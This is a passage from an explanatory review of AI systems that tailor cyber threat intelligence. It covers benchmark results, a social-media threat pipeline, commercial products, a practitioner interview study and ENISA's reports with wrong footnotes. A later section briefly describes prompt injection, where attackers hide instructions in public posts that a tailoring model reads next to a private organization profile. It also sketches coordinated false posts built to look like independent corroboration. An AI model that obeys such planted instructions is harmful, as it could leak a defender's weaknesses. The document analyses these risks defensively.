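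With CTIFoundry, GPT-5.4 reached an average F1 of 0.829 over nine tasks, compared with 0.610 in the baseline. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved more, from 0.470 to 0.745. With CTIFoundry's organized data, Haiku outscored GPT-5.4 without it and made about half as many tool calls as Haiku had in the baseline. The benchmark suits this method, since the right answer to many of its questions is one of the official links that CTIFoundry stores. The gain disappeared on the one task without such a structure.

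Cheng and colleagues' guarantee of "zero fabricated identifiers" covers only the index, where software checks every identifier against the official catalogues. When the agent answers a question, it can still pick the wrong identifier or write one that doesn't exist.

### Checking social media posts

News of an attack often appears on social media before it reaches official catalogues, but it is mixed with spam, rumours and jokes. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system that collected 873,973 posts from X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord over 31 days in March and April 2026. The system groups posts that share indicators or have similar summaries, and a model discards groups it rates as low severity. Four agents investigate the rest using sources such as domain registration records and CVE databases. They examine the attackers' servers, the attack's method and spread, and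 the people behind it.

Two models from different companies then evaluate the collected evidence without access to each other's verdicts. Either can request more evidence, and TIBlender issues a report only if both approve. It issued 8,288 reports and cost about $37 a day to run.

Two security engineers audited 1,000 of the reports and found that 20 described no threat a defender could act on and 38 contained at least one indicator that the evidence didn't support. In 12 of those 20, the AI had mistaken the websites of security companies or news outlets for the attackers' own.

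The number of threats TIBlender missed is harder to estimate. The engineers found real threats in 0.6% of a sample of the low-severity groups and 0.9% of a sample that the judges had rejected. Nakano and colleagues call these false negative rates, but they are shares of the discarded groups rather than of the real threats. TIBlender discarded 172,683 groups as low in severity, so 0.6% is about 1,000 missed threats, against roughly 8,100 sound reports. Recall is therefore about 0.88, though with sampling error it could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.98. Posts lost before the grouping stage would lower it further.

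Six public feeds also carried 1,126 of TIBlender's indicators and CVEs, and TIBlender was ahead of the feeds on only 18.7% of them. Its best result was to detect a CVE under attack 13.4 days before the US government listed it as exploited.

In one report, posts on different platforms supported each other. In April 2026, attackers were spreading malware through the website of CPUID, which makes popular tools for monitoring computer hardware. Users on Reddit complained of tampered downloads, and analysts on X had separately noticed that download links led to an unfamiliar server. On Discord, TIBlender found only a shared news article, which added little evidence of its own.

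Most of its reports have less support than this. Only 24.2% drew on more than one platform, and only 11% of those on software vulnerabilities did. The others might still rest on several posts from one platform, or on what the agents found in outside databases. But nine of the 15 major errors in the audit were exaggerated severity ratings in reports with a single source. The two judges' agreement doesn't make up for this. Using different models guards against one model's quirks, but both judges can still be wrong if the evidence they share is wrong.

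### When repetition looks like confirmation

Suppose the hospital puts the chance that criminals are attacking its model of gateway at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a typical source is three times as likely to report such attacks if they are real as if they aren't. Each independent source then multiplies the odds by three:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 3^k$$

One report raises the probability to 43%, and three independent reports raise it to 87%. If two of the three only repeat the other, $k$ is still 1 and the probability stays at 43%, but a system that counts articles instead of observers will put it at 87%.

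This mistake is easy to make with open sources because news sites rewrite vendors' posts and one another's articles. The Threat Research Agent's report on the MikroTik routers started from a news article and listed three related articles. One was the original research by the security company Infoblox, and the agent had marked the other two as linking back to it. A reader could count these as four separate sources, though they probably all rest on one set of observations. In the TIBlender audit, one faulty report had treated reposted intelligence as a new incident.

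An AI system can also mistake one source for several. If it stores a model's summary of a vendor's claim, a later search may retrieve both the claim and the summary and present them as two documents that agree. Similarly, unrelated criminals who rent the same server can look like one large campaign because they share an indicator.

Attackers could exploit this by posting one false claim from several accounts on several platforms, which might persuade defenders to block a harmless service or chase a decoy. A system that groups posts by shared indicators would put the planted posts together, where they would appear to corroborate each other. If the attackers had also registered the domain they named, a lookup would confirm that it existed. Nakano and colleagues list among TIBlender's limitations that they did not test it against organized deception.

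A reader can catch an invented reference, like the false footnotes in reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by trying to open it. This check doesn't catch a copied claim, because the link works and the cited page contains the claim. Removing near-identical texts catches crude copies but not rewritten ones, and a rule requiring several publishers would accept a claim from five news sites that all took it from the same blog post. The system has to trace each claim back to whoever first observed it. The hospital can also make its own observation by searching the gateway's logs for signs of the attack.

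## Products, practitioners' experience and a published failure

Several companies already sell AI tools that tailor threat intelligence to the customer. They publish plenty about what the tools do but very little about their accuracy.

### What four products know about their customers

Microsoft introduced its Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent in March 2025 as part of Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. According to Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)*, the agent reads the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's Defender software has found on the customer's machines. The customer specifies its industry and region, how many vulnerabilities to research, how many days to look back and who receives the briefing. The agent then looks for active threats against those vulnerabilities, choosing each step based on the last, and emails a briefing that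 includes the possible impact on the organization. Microsoft says customers can run the agent once or every 24 hours.

In the hospital example, reports arrived and the system searched the organization profile for a match. Microsoft's agent instead starts with the hospital's weaknesses and works toward the attackers, so any software flaw the briefing mentions should be one the hospital has. The agent may miss attacks that need no software flaw, such as a caller persuading an employee to give up a password, although the industry setting could bring some of them in. None of the settings lets the hospital enter its own questions.

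Scanning also works better when a gateway is replaced, because it doesn't rely on a busy technician to update the list. However, the gateway faces the internet, and Microsoft's tool for examining internet-facing systems is an optional extra for this agent. A hospital without that tool might still get reports that don't mention the gateway.

*Cyware Launches ‘Last Mile’ AI Agents for Small Firms* (gHale, 2026) describes a product for the smaller members of threat-sharing networks, such as a water cooperative with one security generalist. The agents record each member's intelligence requirements and compare every incoming advisory with the member's sector, technology and environment. The member gets daily guidance on what matters and what to do first. This could help organizations that have never written down their requirements. But the network's central hub curates the intelligence before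 it reaches the agents, so they can't recover an advisory that the hub has dropped.

Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, also lets customers write requirements or choose them from templates, and links its alerts to those requirements. An AI feature summarizes the alerts for each requirement, and Flashpoint promises that every summary is "fully reference-backed". Templates save a small team from writing requirements from scratch, but hospitals that picked the same template about ransomware in healthcare would all have the same requirement.

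Intel 471's Agent471, launched in July 2026, seems to have the least information about the customer. Mitchell (2026), in *Intel 471 launches AI tools for Verity471 platform*, describes it as an assistant that searches the intelligence a customer subscribes to, connects separate reports and identifies when different names refer to the same attackers. A second tool, MCP471, feeds Intel 471's intelligence into AI systems the customer already uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude. This leaves most of the tailoring to the customer, who can combine the intelligence with data from its own network.

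| Product | Knowledge of the customer | Output | Means of checking | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Briefing Agent | Vulnerabilities, industry, region | Emailed briefing | Log of the agent's steps | No step described before the email goes out |
| Cyware's Last Mile Agents | Requirements, sector, technology, environment | Daily guidance | Not stated | Members act for themselves; Cyware plans automated action |
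| Flashpoint's summaries | Requirements | Summaries of alerts | References | Flashpoint says people stay in control |
| Intel 471's Agent471 | The intelligence it subscribes to | Answers for analysts | Citations | Not stated |

Approval matters most when a product sends text straight to its readers. Microsoft's briefing can go to a whole distribution list, including executives who have no easy way to check it. Analysts can inspect a log of the agent's steps and give the briefing a thumbs up or down, but the email may have gone out by then. The log is also less useful for checking a sentence than a citation beside it.

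### Speed without accuracy

The results companies advertise are mostly about speed. Microsoft promises reports in four to five minutes, according to CRN's *Microsoft Debuts Security Copilot Agents*, and states in its documentation that the manual work can take hours or days. This saves a lot of time if the briefing is right. LocalIntel's report on the Denver router was also quick, but it contained two mistakes.

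Microsoft's documentation gives no accuracy figures for the Briefing Agent, and the published tests of the company's Threat Research Agent didn't measure how well its output fit the customer.

Elastic, which sells search and security software, has built a system for its own security team. Fixed database queries first close obvious false alarms. AI agents then investigate the remaining alerts on employees' devices, in the cloud and in online applications, and assemble a case for an analyst to open. Elastic says an investigation that used to take 30 minutes now takes less than three, though this is another measure of speed and comes from a company demonstrating its own product.

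Elastic's system triages alarms from its own network and doesn't produce threat intelligence, but its division of labour would suit a system that does. Ordinary software can compare the gateway's version number with the affected versions more reliably than a language model can, and with less computation. The risk is the same as in the hospital example, because an analyst is unlikely to look again at an alarm that a fixed rule has wrongly closed.

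### Flashpoint's survey

In October 2026, Flashpoint published a survey about AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. A quarter of respondents were using them, 20% were running pilots, 35% were considering adopting them within 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans to. Two news reports on these figures had nearly opposite headlines: *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) and *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026).

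Palmer describes the 35% as examining the potential of adoption, while Gibson says they plan to adopt agents. Gibson also reports that 75% of teams are "still evaluating" agents, which must include the 20% with no plans to use them. It's unclear how much of the use is for threat intelligence, because Gibson refers to agents that support threat intelligence teams, while Palmer refers to cybersecurity teams in general and lists tasks as different as retrieving information and blocking internet addresses.

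Neither article gives the number of respondents. Every percentage they report is a multiple of five, which would be unlikely in a large survey unless Flashpoint rounded its figures. A sample of 20 would produce this pattern. In that case, only five respondents were using agents, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 11% to 47%.

Flashpoint sells AI tools for threat intelligence, so it benefits if the survey shows growing budgets and customers who haven't yet bought. Half of the respondents expected their budgets to rise and none expected a cut. The complaints are probably less affected by Flashpoint's interests. 65% of respondents reported problems with alert noise and false positives, and 55% reported a shortage of analyst time. One respondent said that a "confidently wrong" agent is worse than a slow one.

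### Good summaries and missing context

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an independent study by Thurner, Jost and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Most worked in Western Europe, and all had experience with LLMs. Each participant sketched an ideal workflow with an LLM and then had to argue against it. The researchers advertised a study about LLMs, so people with little interest in the technology are probably under-represented.

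Almost all the practitioners found LLMs helpful for summarizing threat intelligence and putting it in context. One security chief said that processing the daily flow of intelligence by hand was impossible. But most rejected LLMs for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

Tailoring intelligence involves both summarizing and making security decisions. Condensing a report about ransomware is summarizing, which these practitioners would leave to a model. Dropping the report because it doesn't apply to the hospital is a security decision, even though it looks like routine sorting. People who would object to a model making that decision could end up accepting it in a product that does both in one step.

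Many participants complained that general-purpose models had no information about their organizations. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without the backup schedule. An engineer who used an LLM to write detection rules found that it lacked knowledge of the products and mixed things up.

These complaints are weak evidence against tailored products, because most of the interviewees weren't using one. Retrieval-augmented generation came up as a remedy in almost all the interviews, but only one participant reported using it, to train new staff. None had fine-tuned a model. The complaints show why giving a model an organization's profile might help, but not how well the model would then perform.

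### Why practitioners blamed their own SOCs

About half of the participants attributed unreliable answers to missing context, and several blamed their own side. An engineer cited "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another described customers whose security products didn't work together, were badly configured or had never been used. A model can't match a threat against an inventory that is scattered across systems it can't read. One manager added that models also lack information about business priorities, which a network scan can't find.

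Better records would have prevented the hospital's mistake about its gateway, but they wouldn't have stopped LocalIntel from making up a reason for the Denver router's port setting. The errors were therefore partly due to the models.

Thurner and colleagues warn that their participants are experts on SOCs rather than LLMs and may have misjudged the causes. One engineer who used LLMs almost every day admitted not fully understanding them. The study also didn't measure how ready each SOC was, so it can't show whether the better-organized ones got better answers. The paper's reviewers called this an important missing piece.

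If the problem is mainly the models, a hospital can expect tailored intelligence to improve with each new release, and models have improved a great deal since the first of these interviews. A new model will help much less if the problem is mainly the hospital's records, in which case the hospital should spend its money on the inventory first.

### Over-reliance and leaks

In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the greatest risk. One manager described how an analyst skips a review because the tool works well, then skips another, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output, and blamed inexperience, time pressure and exhaustion, among other things. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. That would be a problem for tools meant to help junior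 staff, and a bigger one for a water cooperative with one generalist.

Most participants wanted LLMs to lean towards false positives, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack. But false positives were already the top complaint in Flashpoint's survey. More false alarms would also add to the time pressure and exhaustion that participants named as causes of over-reliance, so analysts might check the LLM's output less carefully.

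Some security chiefs didn't want a person to check everything, arguing that the number of alerts makes automation essential. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to suspicious logins. An analyst pointed out that wrongly locking an account does little harm because an administrator can unlock it the next day. But if a threat report is wrongly dropped, the people who should have received it won't know to complain.

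Participants also rated the impact of a data leak as high, and all but one distrusted LLM providers. Almost all agreed that running models on their own premises would easily solve the problem. Even so, 19 of the 25 said their SOCs used commercial cloud models, and only seven reported using self-hosted ones. One security chief had seen employees forward company data to private email accounts to paste it into ChatGPT.

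Tailoring increases the harm a breach could do, because an organization profile that lists unpatched machines would help an attacker. Many participants, without being asked, brought up prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A tailoring system is an obvious target because it reads the private profile alongside public reports and posts, which attackers can write. Self-hosting keeps the profile away from an outside provider, but it doesn't stop the model from reading a malicious post. Limited permissions reduce the possible damage. Microsoft's setup instructions, for example, create a role that lets the agent read vulnerability data but not change it.

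### ENISA's wrong footnotes

The best-known published failure comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, grew suspicious of two threat reports that ENISA published in October and November 2025 because some passages seemed unconvincing and many source links didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on reporting by Der Spiegel.

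A dead link doesn't prove that an AI invented it, since websites often move their pages. One address was more revealing because it supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group but contained the name APT29, while Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A language model could easily have made up such an address by combining a familiar company with a familiar name for the group.

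ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and said that it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". This explanation is possible, because a model that rewrites a passage also rewrites any web addresses in it and can replace a real one with a plausible imitation. Sources therefore need to be checked after the last AI edit, since an earlier check would miss this damage. A safer method is to withhold the addresses from the model and have ordinary software insert them afterwards.

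"All it would have taken was one click," said Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers. Dietrich presumably meant one click per link. A single footnote chosen at random had only a 5% chance of being wrong. For someone who checks $n$ of the 492 footnotes, the chance of finding at least one of the 26 errors is:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{466}{n}}{\binom{492}{n}}$$

Checking ten footnotes gives a 42% chance of finding at least one faulty one, and reaching 95% takes about 53. A quick spot check could easily have missed the problem. Software can try all 492 links in minutes, but a person still has to read the pages that open, because they may not support the claims that cite them. A sentence with a wrong footnote may still be true.

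ENISA wrote these reports for a general audience, so the case doesn't show whether AI can match threats to one organization. But it suggests that errors in tailored reports would be harder to find. Outsiders caught ENISA's mistakes because anyone could read the reports and try the links. A hospital's briefing has to stay private, and some of its references would point to internal records that outsiders can't open.
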